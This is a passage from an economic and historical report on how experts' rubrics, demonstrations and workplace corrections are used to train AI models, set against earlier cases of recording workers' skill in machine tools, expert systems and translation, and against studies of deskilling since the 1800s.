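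Public sources may not keep up, though. Programmers posted more than 200,000 new questions a month on the forum Stack Overflow at its peak in 2014 and about 1,400 in July 2026, according to figures Catrinescu collected. The decline began before AI chatbots arrived and sped up afterward. If people stop explaining their work in public, AI developers may have to pay for more of the explanations.

#### Rubrics written by AI

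In fields without an automatic check, the closest substitute for an expert's rubric is one that an AI model writes. Gunjal and colleagues' HealthBench scores, 32.0% with AI-written rubrics that used no reference answer and 34.8% with physicians' rubrics, allow a rough estimate of how much the expert adds. The same model scored 23.9% after training on overall marks from an AI judge, with no rubric at all:

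(32.0 − 23.9) ÷ (34.8 − 23.9) ≈ 0.74

AI-written rubrics thus achieved about three quarters of the gain that physicians' rubrics did, and the physicians' remaining contribution was about three points.

This estimate probably understates what experts contribute to training the most capable models. The experiment trained a small model using rubrics written by a stronger one, but a company training the world's strongest model has no stronger model to write them. The AI that wrote the rubrics had also learned from people, possibly including paid experts, so the experiment measures what new expert work adds to the expertise already in existing models.

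*Rubricon* (Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues, 2026) automated rubric writing more thoroughly. Its system has an AI model draft five rubrics for a task, then tests each criterion on sample answers from a strong model and a weak one. It keeps the draft that best separates the two. Then it looks for gaps, partly by producing deliberately bad answers and checking whether the rubric catches their faults. Finally, it deletes criteria that an evasive answer could satisfy or that the weak model meets noticeably more often than the strong one.

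The resulting rubrics ranked answers somewhat as experts' rubrics did, with an average correlation of 0.43 across four tests. Training a small model on them raised its HealthBench score 20.5% above its starting score. The researchers didn't train a comparison model on physicians' rubrics, so the experiment doesn't show how much physicians would have added. Their system was also given sample answers written by physicians, so the experiment didn't test how it would do with no expert material.

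Deleting criteria in this way can remove good ones. Suppose a client asks about a filing deadline without saying when the damage was discovered. A careful lawyer might write a criterion that rewards asking for the date. If the strong model tends to guess the date while the weak one asks, the system treats the criterion as misleading and removes it. The method assumes that stronger models give better answers, which is usually true but fails for errors that get worse as models improve.

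Tkachenko and colleagues work for Handshake, which sells expert data and so has some reason to value it. They recommend that experts always review AI-written rubrics, and say this still takes enormously less time than writing rubrics from scratch. If they are right, using AI to write rubrics will reduce the expert hours developers buy per rubric more than it reduces experts' influence on what models learn.

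Other comparisons give mixed results. In *RubricHub* (2026), a model scored 62.1 on HealthBench after training on automatically generated rubrics and 47.7 after training on other open rubric data. In *AdaRubric* (2026), five experts rated rubrics for online and software tasks, giving AI-written ones 4.1 to 4.3 out of 5 and expert-designed ones 4.4 to 4.6. The AI-written rubrics mostly fell short on unusual cases, such as a website that asks visitors to prove they are human.

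*RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found a much larger gap, the one Chen and colleagues reported. In its test, AI judges must pick the answer people preferred in each of 1,147 pairs. The best-known models were right 47% to 60% of the time with rubrics they wrote themselves, and 73% to 85% of the time with human rubrics. Letting a model write 32 rubrics instead of four didn't help. One model got 75% right with just two items from a human rubric, far more than with a full rubric of its own.

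The researchers chose pairs in which the worse answer looked better, for example because it was longer or more confident, so the gap is probably smaller on ordinary questions. Most pairs concerned general chat, programming and science rather than professional work. Still, progress on this test has been slow. Seven months later, Tkachenko and colleagues' method reached 59.8% on the same pairs, even though they left out near-ties.

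#### Documents and workplace logs

AI can also learn standards from work that experts did for somebody else. *FinProBench* (2026) derived rubrics from 1,723 real documents produced in 57 financial occupations. A well-worded prompt was enough when a model had already learned the conventions of a job, but unwritten standards specific to a role had to come from the documents. Because one role's standards apply to many tasks, the method reduced the effort per task by an estimated factor of 6.7. *VADE* (2026) similarly turns professional sources in finance, law, energy and medicine into training tasks with checkable answers, though its training set for medicine has only 68 tasks.

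*Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) uses expert writing more directly. An AI looks for criteria that distinguish experts' prose from a model's, and training then rewards the model for meeting them. The process repeats until the criteria no longer distinguish the two. This method greatly improved a model's academic writing, fiction and encyclopedia entries, and the novelists whose prose it used did not have to write rubrics. However, the criteria do not yet fully capture what makes the experts' work good.

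Corrections made at work can serve the same purpose. *The Digital Apprentice* (Weber and Taneja, 2026) proposes an AI assistant that drafts work for a professional and stores each correction. The assistant immediately uses the corrections to guide later drafts, and the company can train a model on them once it has enough. In a small trial, drafts based on a professional's raw documents scored at most 0.80 out of 1, while drafts that also drew on explicit descriptions of the professional's method and style scored 0.96. An AI judge gave the scores, partly for resemblance to that professional's method, so the trial is stronger evidence of better imitation than of better work.

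These methods make it less likely that restricting paid training would slow automation much. If contractors stopped writing rubrics for financial analysis, developers could license old reports or ask client firms for corrected drafts. These materials still come from experts, but the experts may not know their work is being used for training, and they can't opt out by turning down a fee.

#### Turning the gain into time

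No published experiment measures how much commissioned expert work adds to a frontier model. A developer could measure this by training two copies of a model with the same computing power and public data, but leaving the commissioned work out of one. Suppose scores on realistic professional tasks normally rise by 20 points a year, and the copy without the commissioned work scores five points lower. The experts' work would then have brought that level of ability forward by about three months. A 40-point gap would mean two years.

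Developers have probably run smaller versions of this test, since they check how each batch of data affects a model before ordering more. They keep paying for expert work despite cheaper alternatives, which suggests that it adds something the alternatives don't yet supply. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas still list data's contribution to AI production as an open problem, and the public experiments can't resolve it because they mostly use small models. Those experiments make it likely that expert-written data speeds up automation in fields without automatic checks, though the speedup could be anywhere from months to years. They give little reason to think that AI would stay out of those fields without such data.

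### What the records leave out

Records of an expert's work can be used to automate only the parts of the job that they capture. Weber and Taneja explain that watching an expert may never reveal everything, because many different ways of thinking would produce the same behavior. Suppose a lawyer strikes out a clause in ten leases. The lawyer may object to the clause in general, or only for small tenants, or because one local judge dislikes it. An AI system that learns the wrong reason will agree with the lawyer on all ten leases but may get the next one wrong.

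Asking the lawyer for the reason helps, but written criteria have gaps too. *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* gives the example of a user who summarizes an economics article in fluent Spanish and asks for help improving their Spanish. A criterion that takes the request literally would reward a beginner's vocabulary list. To avoid this, the paper's rubric writers restate what the user wants before they draft criteria.

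AI-written rubrics are less reliable when a question omits needed information. In one example from Zhang and colleagues, a user asks what the savings will be on 120,000 over 30 years but gives no interest rate. The human rubric rewards an answer that points out the omission and asks for the rate. The AI-written one checks the arithmetic, so an answer that assumes 3% and calculates a total scores higher. A model trained on many such rubrics would learn to invent missing facts. *RubricRAG* (2026) found that AI-written rubrics also miss the detailed clinical criteria in human ones, though they came somewhat closer when the AI was first given human rubrics for similar questions. A modest collection of expert rubrics might therefore improve many more automated ones.

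A good rubric doesn't guarantee good marking either. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, AI judges with human rubrics chose wrongly in at least 15% of cases. Sometimes a judge identified that an answer failed an essential requirement but chose it anyway because its explanation was better.

The records also cover few kinds of work. Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* compares 29 AI tests with the US government's list of 923 occupations and 18,797 tasks. It counts a task as covered if at least five test questions involve it. Only 924 tasks, about 5%, meet that standard, and they are spread across 208 occupations. Mercor estimates that Americans spend 90% of their working hours on tasks with little or no coverage. Five of the seven legal occupations have covered tasks, compared with 12 of 89 for healthcare practitioners and nine of 62 in education. The tests cover many of a lawyer's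 tasks but almost none of a legal secretary's.

The map shows where public tests exist, not what AI can do or what experts have recorded. It excludes tests that leading models have already mastered, so it may miss the tasks AI does best. It also leaves out developers' private training data. Mercor, which sells the expert work that would fill the gaps, calls the results provisional and says the short list of tests makes coverage look lower than it is. A gap also doesn't mean a job is safe from automation, since a model that has learned to draft contracts may be able to handle a legal secretary's letters even if no one has tested it on them.

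### When a model has learned the task

Dzieza's contractors complained that projects vanished and assignments kept getting harder, which is what one would expect if work runs out once models have learned a task. The training method makes this likely, because once all of a model's memos on suing a builder earn 10 out of 10, none stands out as better than the rest and the model can learn nothing more from the rubric. *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* therefore recommends tasks on which models succeed only some of the time. A lawyer who specializes in questions that the model now always gets right has little left to sell to AI developers, however useful those answers are to clients.

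However, a canceled project doesn't prove that a model has mastered the work, and some work returns because the world changes. In finance, the answers to many test questions depend on the date, and *FinAutoRubric* (2026) notes that moving a test to a new date requires repeating the experts' work for each item. Changes in law and medicine may create similar demand, but an update usually takes less time than the original, and the developer can hire someone else to write it.

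The platforms' order records could show whether training work leads to lost jobs. For example, they would show when developers stopped buying rubrics for lease reviews, and law firms' bills would show whether clients then paid for fewer hours of lease review. If those hours fell soon after the orders stopped, and hours for similar legal tasks that nobody had recorded fell less, that would be evidence that the recorded judgment had helped replace lawyers. If the hours held steady, the model might have learned to pass the rubric without becoming good enough to do the work.

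## Earlier cases of recording workers' skill: machine tools, expert systems and translation

Companies have previously recorded skilled people's work to run machines, and some of the cases are old enough to show what followed. Factory engineers recorded machinists' movements on tape in the 1940s, programmers wrote down specialists' rules in the 1980s, and translation agencies have stored translators' sentences for more than 25 years.

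### Machine tools

Machine tools, such as lathes and milling machines, cut metal into parts. In the 1940s, skilled machinists guided them by hand, turning wheels and moving levers to follow an engineering drawing. After the Second World War, engineers developed two ways to make the machines run by themselves.

In the record-playback system that General Electric (GE) built, a machinist made the first part in the ordinary way while the equipment recorded the machine's movements on magnetic tape. Playing the tape back repeated the cuts, so an unskilled worker could load the metal and take out the finished parts. The machinist didn't have to explain anything, because the tape recorded movements that came from years of practice.

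Numerical control started from the drawing instead. A programmer in an office worked out every cut in advance and wrote coded instructions, which the machine read from punched tape. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology built the first such machine for the US Air Force in the early 1950s. Programming was slow and expensive because the programmer had to anticipate everything, and someone then had to test the program on the machine and correct it. With record-playback, the machinist could fix mistakes while making the first part.

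Numerical control won out over record-playback. In *Forces of Production*, a history of this automation, David Noble argues that managers preferred it because it moved control of the work off the shop floor. Some of his best evidence comes from GE's own staff, such as Earl Troup, who recalled that with record-playback the machinist still decided the cutting speed, the number of cuts and therefore the output. Numerical control gave those decisions to management, he said, "and why shouldn't we have control over it?" Bethlehem Steel had complained to GE that its operators limited how many steel rolls they finished a day, to eight, for example.

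Record-playback had technical faults too. It copied any errors in the pattern the machine traced, and it lost accuracy in both recording and playback. It could make only what a machinist could already make by hand, while the Air Force wanted more complicated shapes. GE also demonstrated an unfinished system and offered it only to companies that built machine tools, so the small workshops that might have wanted it may never have heard of it. Noble acknowledges these problems but considers the reliance on machinists the main obstacle. Part of his case rests on what engineers remembered decades later, which makes it easier to accept that control was a factor than that it was the main one.

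Machinists were in a stronger position when factories recorded their work than when factories programmed the machines without them, because recording required a machinist to make a new tape for every new part. In 1968 Erik Christenson, a consultant with Britain's Trades Union Congress, studied automated machine tools in British factories. He found that machinists had kept control of the process and their old pay scale only where the factory used record-playback or another form of manual programming.

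But numerical control didn't have to push machinists aside. B. Kuttner, who ran Computer Tool and Die Systems, objected to Noble's argument in a 1984 letter to The New York Review of Books. Kuttner wrote that about 90% of the machines were in small workshops, most with fewer than 50 employees, where the machinist who used to cut by hand now also planned how the machine would cut. He said the job required more skill than before, calling the change "the opposite of deskilling," and that he had never seen it succeed without an experienced machinist in charge. He granted that aircraft companies had separated programming from cutting.

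James Fallows, who had reviewed Noble's book for the magazine, partly agreed. He admired the history but doubted that automation almost inevitably deskills workers. He also doubted Kuttner's figures, because a 1983 survey found that 60% of numerically controlled equipment was in plants with more than 100 employees. Workshops of the size Kuttner described therefore had at most 40%, so Kuttner's experience may have been typical of small shops but not of the industry.

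The division of work also depended on the law. Norwegian companies had to involve unions when they introduced new technology, and according to Noble's *Social Choice in Machine Design*, they trained all their operators as programmers.

In *Numerically Controlled Machine Tools and Worker Skills*, Keefe (1991) followed 57 jobs in the US machinery industry through 30 years of numerical control and found that the average skill required fell by 1% or did not change significantly, depending on the measure. Some jobs may have come to require more skill and others less. In case studies from 1984, the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment found that operating a numerically controlled machine was less challenging than operating a conventional one, while maintenance work had become more challenging.

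Anyone with a gauge and the drawing can check whether a finished part is the right size, so factories could judge most of the output without a machinist. Working out why a part was wrong took more skill. Metal varies and cutting tools wear down, and Noble writes that the designers of both systems wrongly assumed operators would rarely need to step in.

#### What computerized tools did to jobs

Numerically controlled tools spread widely only in the 1970s, after Japanese companies designed cheaper ones and microprocessors replaced specialized hardware. *Computerized Machine Tools and the Transformation of US Manufacturing* (Boustan, Choi and Clingingsmith, 2022) estimated the tools' effect on jobs.

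A simple comparison of factories that bought the tools with factories that didn't would be misleading, since growing companies buy more equipment. The economists instead calculated how exposed each industry was to the new technology:

exposure = sum over all tool types of (share of the industry's tools in 1958 × computerized share of exports of that tool)

The exports are the combined total for Japan, Germany and Italy from 1971 to the given year. An industry whose tools in 1958 were 60% lathes and 40% grinding machines would have an exposure of 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.34, or 34%, if half of exported lathes and a tenth of exported grinding machines were computerized. The 1958 shares predate the technology, and the exports reflect what foreign engineers could computerize more than what American managers wanted. By 1990 exposure had reached 38% in aircraft manufacturing but only about 25%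 in motor vehicles, which relied on tools that were slower to be computerized.

The table converts the main estimates to approximate percentages. Each row gives the change that went with 10 points more exposure.

| Outcome in the industry | Change |
|---|---|
| Value added per worker | 9% higher |
| Production workers | 11% fewer |
| Workers with a high school education or less | 14% to 21% fewer |
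| College graduates | 19% more |
| Workers who were not union members | 15% fewer |
| Union members | No clear change |

Total employment in exposed industries fell slightly, but by too little to rule out chance. In the places where those industries clustered, computerized tools explain about two thirds of the average fall between 1970 and 2000 in the share of people working in metal manufacturing. Overall employment there held up because people found other jobs, mainly in factories that worked with other materials.

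About 45% of metalworkers belonged to a union in the early 1970s. Unions may have protected their members by slowing the purchase of new machines or by bargaining over jobs. Boustan and colleagues think bargaining is more likely. When General Motors brought computerized tools to its plant in Linden, New Jersey, the union negotiated buyouts and job guarantees rather than opposing the tools.

Some workers went back to school. A ten-point increase in exposure to computerized machine tools raised enrollment in higher education by 2.5 percentage points among men in metal manufacturing without a bachelor's degree, whose average enrollment rate was about 5%. Colleges expanded their courses in computerized machining at the same time.

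The industry estimates compare only seven groups of industries, and the increase in graduates disappears when the economists leave out precision mechanisms, the most exposed group. The fall in production jobs remains whichever group they leave out. But these estimates measure how machinists were affected by the automation of their work, not by the recording of their skill. Boustan and colleagues describe numerical control as codifying skilled operators' movements, whereas in Noble's account programmers wrote the instructions from drawings so that they would not need the operators.

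### Expert systems

An expert system is a program that applies rules, typically in the form "if this is true, conclude that." Its builders could not work from drawings and had to get the rules from people who knew the subject. Digital Equipment Corporation used an expert system called XCON, or R1, to work out which components a customer's computer order needed. Its rules covered which parts could go together and what the customer's site allowed. *A Natural History of Expert Systems* (1989) describes XCON as still in use and one of the most successful systems of its kind.

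Programmers known as knowledge engineers got the rules largely by interviewing specialists. *Interviewing for knowledge*, a guide for these engineers, recommends starting with general questions and moving to specific ones. An engineer might ask a doctor how an examination usually goes, then which signs suggest an infection, then whether the diagnosis would change if the patient had no fever. The engineer could then turn each answer into a rule or an exception to one.

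Many specialists found such questions hard to answer. Spangler, Ray and Hamaker examine what researchers called the paradox of expertise in *Knowledge acquisition for expert system development*: the more practiced people become, the less able they are to explain what they do. A doctor who sees at a glance that a child is seriously ill may give a textbook reason that played no part in the judgment. A system built on that reason will fail on some patients, and the engineer has to come back with more questions. Spangler and colleagues add that ordinary programming skills helped little with this work.

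Engineers sometimes collected knowledge faster. At the company Expertech, 18 general practitioners spent a weekend recording how they made diagnoses. But *The nature of expertise and its elicitation for business expert systems*, which describes that experiment, argues for keeping experts closely involved at every stage of development. In fields where knowledge kept changing, experts also had to help update the rules after the system was running.

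The difficulty of getting knowledge out of experts became known as the knowledge acquisition bottleneck. *Knowledge Acquisition*, on computer scientist Tom Gruber's website, calls it the main reason expert systems never became widespread. Most businesses chose databases, which were much easier to build and maintain.

Some people had expected heavy job losses. In the mid-1980s, an essay in The New York Review of Books warned that expert systems would let employers hand expertise to less-trained, lower-paid workers, and that financial analysts and production controllers were among the most at risk. The technology spread so little that it can't have displaced many workers.

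It is unclear whether even a successful system displaced the experts who supplied its rules. XCON may have, since it took over a well-defined, repetitive task. But its long use is consistent with Digital dismissing the people who had configured orders, assigning them to maintain the rules, or hiring fewer of them as sales grew.

Experts could at least inspect the rules the engineers had recorded. If XCON chose the wrong cable, someone who knew the job could trace the choice back to the faulty rule. This took the same knowledge as writing the rules, so a company that relied on an expert system had a reason to keep some experts.

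### Translation

In translation, companies built up records of workers' skill without interviewing anyone. A translation memory is a database that stores each original sentence beside its human translation. Translators use it to keep terms consistent and avoid translating the same sentence twice. Agencies also use it to pay translators less for new sentences that resemble stored ones.

Yamada (2026) explains in *Translators as Invisible Teachers of AI* that the same database makes ideal training data, since every pair contains a task and an answer to imitate. In effect, translators had been writing demonstrations for years. Developers trained successive generations of translation software on paired sentences, many from government documents, film subtitles and volunteers' work. The Transformer, the design behind today's language models, also began as a translation system in 2017. Current models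 learn mostly from ordinary text in one language at a time, so translators' work explains only part of what they can do.

Translators had little control over this. Their contracts usually gave the translation memory to the agency or the client, and some large agencies used it to build their own translation software. Developers also collected translations from the web without contacting the translators. Translators rarely faced the experts' dilemma over whether to sell their knowledge, because they had already handed it over with each job.

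Many agencies now have a machine translate first and pay a person to correct the result, which the industry calls post-editing. Yamada points out that these corrections also serve as training data, though the editors' pay seldom reflects it.

#### Jobs and pay

Machine translation had been slowing the growth of the translation profession for more than a decade by June 2024, when Michigan Public (2024) reported that "the great AI massacre of translator jobs has not arrived." The Oxford economic historians Llanos-Paredes and Frey compared 695 local labor markets in the United States and found that translator employment did worse where Google Translate adoption was higher. Frey, writing for the discussion forum Convoco, estimates that about 28,000 more translator jobs would otherwise have been created between 2010 and 2023. The loss was easy to miss because jobs that are never created don't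 lead to layoffs.

More recently, the number of translation jobs has fallen. According to the Financial Times' *How AI has de-skilled translation* (2026), translators' share of US employment is almost 20% below its peak, and their typical pay has dropped below the economy-wide average for the first time. Those figures exclude freelancers, who have probably fared worse. New translation projects on large online marketplaces fell by almost half in the two years after ChatGPT's release. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) describes research in which freelance translators completed fewer tasks and earned less after ChatGPT appeared, while web developers completed and earned more.

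Translators who move to post-editing often take a large pay cut. Petr Čermoch, who translates television subtitles into Czech, told the Financial Times that one big agency cut its rate from $5 to $1.50 per minute of video when it introduced post-editing. To earn $30 an hour, a translator could spend ten minutes on each minute of video at the old rate, but only three at the new one. A translator of legal, financial and academic texts reported cuts of about 50%.

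Agencies justify the lower rates by expecting editors to work much faster than translators. But Mark Rawson, who translates between English and Chinese, finds checking a machine's version properly two or three times harder than translating, because he has to study both texts at once.

#### Who still checks the output

Post-editors oversee AI output, so these pay cuts affect whether anyone catches its errors. Many experienced translators told the Financial Times that they refuse post-editing work and that less skilled people are taking their place. Beginners can therefore still enter the trade, but many will start by correcting machine translations instead of translating. If people learn to notice bad translations by translating, some of these beginners may never learn to, which would be non-formation within a job that still exists.

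This evidence comes from interviews with people who have reason to resent the change. For a better test, researchers could plant errors in machine translations and count how many editors catch. They could then compare editors who spent years translating first with editors who have only ever corrected machine translations. Both groups would need the same time limit, since three minutes of work per minute of video may not be enough for either group.

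Some translators are reasonably content. The *Translators work related quality of life survey report 2025* (2025), based on 381 members of Britain's Institute of Translation and Interpreting, found moderately high satisfaction with work overall, but low scores for control at work and career prospects. A survey of members is likely to miss people who have left the profession. Members who did more post-editing also enjoyed it more, perhaps because people who like it accept more of it. Flanagan, Jensen and colleagues found that many of the 79 Danish translators they studied feared post-editing would leave them less creative satisfaction and less say over their work.

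As with machine tools, much depends on who decides how to use the technology. *Locating Translation as a Craft in the Age of AI* (2026) found that translators have uses for AI tools, but that others often deploy them in ways that reduce translators to fixing a nearly finished text. The market also seems to be splitting. *Sociotechnical Effects of Machine Translation* (2025) describes a threat to cheaper work, but continuing demand for excellent translators and healthy employment in language technology.

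A factory can measure a metal part, but clients who buy a translation often can't read it. If editing gets worse, they may not find out until a reader complains. Some companies have begun to drop the human editor because they are satisfied with unedited machine translation. That may be sensible for a hotel review, but somebody who knows both languages still needs to check the dosage instructions on a medicine.

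### How rubric writing compares

A record-playback tape resembles a demonstration used to train AI, since both record what an expert did without requiring the expert to explain it. But a tape could reproduce only the part that the machinist had already made, while a model trained on lawyers' demonstrations or rubrics can write memos on questions those lawyers never considered. Machinists would have had new tapes to make for as long as designs kept changing, whereas rubric writers have work only while models still do badly at something the writers know.

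Numerical control is more like training on rubrics that an AI model writes, because both reduce the need for the expert. The machinists' history suggests that experts whose skill can be recorded may keep more influence than experts who can be bypassed. It also suggests that contractors can bargain only so far, because developers who found them too expensive or demanding would have more reason to look for ways to do without them. Today's contractors are in a weaker position than the machinists were, because they have nothing like the metalworkers' unions to negotiate job guarantees.

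Writing a rubric is most like writing rules for an expert system, and in both cases experts struggle to put their tacit knowledge into words. But an expert system had to produce its answers from the rules, so a missing rule could leave it unable to answer. A rubric is only used to score answers, which the model produces from everything else it has learned. A lawyer can award points for a persuasive opening without being able to explain how to write one. Tacit knowledge is therefore less of a bottleneck for rubrics, and the failure of expert systems to spread is little reason to expect that AI trained on rubrics will also fail to spread. Errors are harder to trace than in an expert system, however, because a lawyer can read the rubric but not what the model learned from it.

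Machinists also had time to adjust. By 2000, three decades after computerized tools began to spread, the motor industry was still less exposed to them than aircraft manufacturing had been in 1990. Metalworkers could move to factories that the technology hadn't reached, but a lawyer who retrains as an accountant may find that the same AI model can do both jobs.

Translation is the closest precedent. Software learned from translators' examples, translated sentences it had never seen, and left many translators checking its work. Rubric writers at least know they are teaching a machine and get paid for it. Translation also suits language models unusually well, and the Financial Times leaves open whether other professions will go the same way. A lawyer, for example, has to find out what the client wants and what happened, and much of that is not in any document.

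If law did change the way translation has, the first sign might be that clients pay for less checking. A firm could keep all its lawyers and still catch fewer errors if clients who used to pay for five hours of drafting would pay for only 20 minutes of review.

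## What two centuries of automation did to skilled work

Automation affected machinists and translators differently, and examples from other trades could support either a hopeful or a gloomy forecast for lawyers and doctors. Economists and sociologists have looked for a general answer by measuring skill across whole industries and countries, in some cases back to the early 1800s. They disagree in large part because they measure different people's skills.

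### Braverman and his critics

In *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974), Harry Braverman, a former coppersmith, made the best-known case that work has lost skill. He argued that capitalism "systematically destroys all-around skills where they exist" because managers separate the planning of work from its execution. They first study how skilled workers do a job and turn it into written rules, as the engineer Frederick Taylor did with machinists in the late nineteenth century. They then keep the planning for themselves and divide the rest into simple steps for lower-paid workers.

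The mathematician Charles Babbage explained in 1832 that splitting up a job saves money because the employer can buy exactly as much skill as each step needs. Suppose a job takes ten hours, of which two require a craftsman paid $50 an hour and eight require only a laborer paid $20 an hour. Having the craftsman do everything costs $500. Splitting the job costs 2 × $50 + 8 × $20 = $260. The employer saves almost half without buying a machine, and the laborers never learn the whole job.

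Taylor's method, like paying experts to demonstrate their work for AI training, starts by recording what skilled people know. But Taylor used the record to instruct other workers, while an AI developer uses it to train a model that may take over planning the work as well as doing it.

In *Marx, Machines, and Skill*, Adler (1990) summarizes several camps of Braverman's critics. Some accept that employers tend to lower skill but think local labor markets and workers' bargaining power can limit this. Others think that employers can choose how to design jobs and that skill therefore follows no single trend. Adler goes further and suggests that skill can rise in the long run even while particular workplaces lose it.

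Adler estimated the long-run trend by giving each type of job in the United States a fixed score for the schooling it required, based on 1950, and applying the scores to the workforces of 1900 and 1970. The average requirement rose from 10.3 to 11.2 years. Professional and technical workers grew from 4.3% of the workforce to 14.5%, and clerical workers from 3% to 17.8%, while farm laborers fell from 17.7% to 1.3%. Even craftsmen and foremen grew, from 10.6% to 13.9%, which is hard to reconcile with Braverman's argument that work was being deskilled.

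Because the scores are fixed, this method rates a craftsman of 1970 as skilled as one of 1900. It captures people moving into different jobs but misses changes within a job, which were Braverman's main concern. For those changes, Adler relies on a review by the sociologist Kenneth Spenner, who found no study showing a long-run fall in the skill of individual occupations. In a separate collection of 197 case studies, some supported Braverman and others contradicted him.

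### The rising demand for schooling

The economists Claudia Goldin and Lawrence Katz argue that technology began to favor educated workers around 1900. Nineteenth-century factories had mostly replaced artisans with machines and less-skilled workers. Factories that adopted electric motors and continuous production needed fewer people to carry materials and feed them into machines, and more who could install, adjust and repair equipment. These workers had to read manuals and drawings, so employers paid educated workers more.

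*The Race between Education and Technology* (Goldin and Katz, 2008) describes the rest of the century as a contest between this demand and the supply of educated people. Pay gaps narrowed when supply grew faster than demand. The share of young Americans who finished high school rose from about 9% in 1910 to about half in 1940. The gaps widened after about 1980, when growth in college education slowed.

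Factory pay records are consistent with a change of direction around that time. *Wage Inequality in American Manufacturing, 1820-1940* (Atack, Margo and Rhode, 2023) finds that pay within American factories became more unequal over the nineteenth century, mainly because of a finer division of labor. Among production workers in Massachusetts, pay then became more equal from the early 1890s to the late 1930s, mainly because the lowest-paid workers caught up. Electrification appears to have been the main reason for this narrowing.

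### Making shoes by hand and by machine

In 1894 Congress asked the commissioner of labor to compare hand and machine production, noting that the people who knew both were "fast passing away." Government agents spent five years on the resulting Hand and Machine Labor study, which describes, task by task, how workers made each of 672 products by hand and by machine.

The study was too complicated for statisticians of the time to analyze, and economists hardly used it until recently. *"Automation" of Manufacturing in the Late Nineteenth Century* (Atack, Margo and Rhode, 2019) illustrates the study's contents with men's lace shoes. A shoemaker working by hand performed 72 tasks, including tracing the customer's feet and carving a wooden form for each pair, which took 54 minutes. The factory bought standard forms and divided the work into 173 tasks, 80 of which used steam power. Across all the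 manufactured goods in the study, machine methods took about a seventh as long as hand methods.

*De-skilling* (Atack, Margo and Rhode, 2024) sorted the workers' job titles by skill and compared who performed each of 4,398 matched operations. It counted craft workers and a very small number of office staff as skilled.

| | Hand method | Machine method |
|---|---|---|
| Skilled workers' average share of the time, all operations | 44% | 13% |
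| The same, where the factory used powered machinery | 44% | 8% |
| The same, where the factory used no power | 43% | 18% |
| Share of a product's operations that the average worker performed | 49% | 9% |

Less-skilled workers took on a larger share of the work in about 36% of operations. Skilled workers lost ground even where the factory used no power, so machines can't be the whole explanation. Atack and colleagues estimate that using power raised the chance of such a shift by about 10 percentage points. Since factories powered 55% of the operations, machinery accounts for about a sixth of the shift:

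0.101 × 0.553 ÷ 0.357 ≈ 0.16

The economists based this estimate on what engineers of the time could mechanize, such as cutting and sewing but not overseeing, rather than on what owners chose to buy. Boustan and colleagues took a similar approach in their study of computerized tools.

The finer division of labor accounts for about 45% of the shift, although the economists do not claim to prove it was the cause. This supports Braverman's view that reorganizing work can lower skill without new machines. It gives less support to the view that managers reorganized work to gain control, because Atack and colleagues trace much of the change to better transport, which gave factories markets large enough to make specialization worthwhile.

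The study probably overstates the loss of skill in manufacturing as a whole, because the agents sought out the most advanced factories. Job titles are also only a rough guide to skill. The economists class a "machine hand" as semi-skilled, but according to a 1912 account, trimming leather by machine took skill and close attention because the machine could easily cut into the shoe.

Factories also created new jobs checking the work. A third of the tasks in machine production had no equivalent in hand production, and about a fifth of these, or 7% of all machine tasks, were supervising workers or inspecting, finishing and packing the goods. An artisan had been responsible for the whole shoe, but no single production worker in the factory was, so someone else had to check that it was sound. Some of the first inspectors may have been shoemakers themselves. As the hand trade disappeared, their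 successors would have had to learn what a good shoe was in some other way.

### Craftsmen since the 1950s

Factories kept replacing craftsmen in the twentieth century, even as demand for schooling grew. Kunst (2019), in *Deskilling among manufacturing production workers*, used wage and employment records from more than 150 countries to track craftsmen such as loom fixers, who adjust and repair looms. In the 86 countries with the most consistent wage records, craftsmen earned about 37% more than other production workers in the 1950s but only about 9% more in the 2000s.

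Craftsmen also became a smaller share of production workers. Across 44 countries, there were on average 4.9 craftsmen for each production worker who wasn't a craftsman in the mid-1970s, and 1.4 in the late 2000s. In a country with exactly those ratios, craftsmen would have gone from 83% of production workers to 58%. The ratio fell in 38 of the 44 countries. Craftsmen's relative pay and numbers changed in step with how much machinery factories used, which suggests that machines were taking over their tasks.

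Craftsmen had about as much schooling as the workers around them, so their higher pay probably reflected skills learned in apprenticeships and on the job. Kunst argues that this reconciles the two readings of history. Demand grew for engineers and office workers with more schooling, as Goldin and Katz found, while production workers' skills lost value, as Braverman argued. Any new skilled tasks seem to have gone mostly to white-collar workers.

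Lower pay for a skill can also reduce how many people learn it. Suppose an apprentice earns half of an ordinary production worker's wage for four years, and so gives up two years of that wage. If qualified craftsmen earn 37% more than ordinary workers, it takes 2 ÷ 0.37 ≈ 5.4 years to earn the money back, and if they earn 9% more, it takes 2 ÷ 0.09 ≈ 22 years. Many people would stop applying well before craftsmen's pay fell to the ordinary wage.

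Kunst recommends stronger safety nets and subsidized retraining so that people remain willing to risk learning a specialized skill. Atack and colleagues suggest that workers facing AI may instead protect themselves by learning several unrelated skills. That could be sensible for each worker but bad for oversight if learning to catch subtle errors takes ten years in one field and few people will commit that long.

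### Why automation raises pay in some jobs and lowers it in others

Autor and Thompson (2025) argue in *Expertise* that the effect of automation on a job depends on whether it removes the easy tasks or the expert ones. Their economic model assumes that an occupation combines several tasks and that each worker must be able to do all the tasks that aren't automated. If a machine takes over the expert tasks, less-trained people can enter the occupation, so employment rises and pay falls. If it takes over the easy tasks, workers spend more time on tasks few others can do, so pay rises and employment falls.

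Computers took over a lot of routine work from both accounting clerks and inventory clerks. Accounting clerks lost much of the basic bookkeeping but kept the problems that required specialized knowledge. Inventory clerks lost their more expert tasks, such as flagging items below the government's support price, and were left with counting, stocking and weighing. The pay figures below are hourly and adjusted for inflation.

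| | 1980 | 2018 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting clerks employed | 1.62 million | 1.11 million | −31% |
| Accounting clerks' pay | $13.07 | $18.17 | +39% |
| Inventory clerks employed | 0.54 million | 1.48 million | +175% |
| Inventory clerks' pay | $14.30 | $12.43 | −13% |

Inventory clerks started out earning more than accounting clerks and ended up earning about a third less. Automation raised the skill required of accounting clerks, though half a million fewer people had that job by the end.

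To test whether the pattern was general, the economists compared official descriptions of 303 occupations from 1977 and 2018. They rated a task as more expert if its description used words that are rare in everyday English and mostly confined to one field, such as "estoppel" in law. A rise of a tenth of a standard deviation in a job's expertise went with about 2% higher pay and 5% lower employment over a decade.

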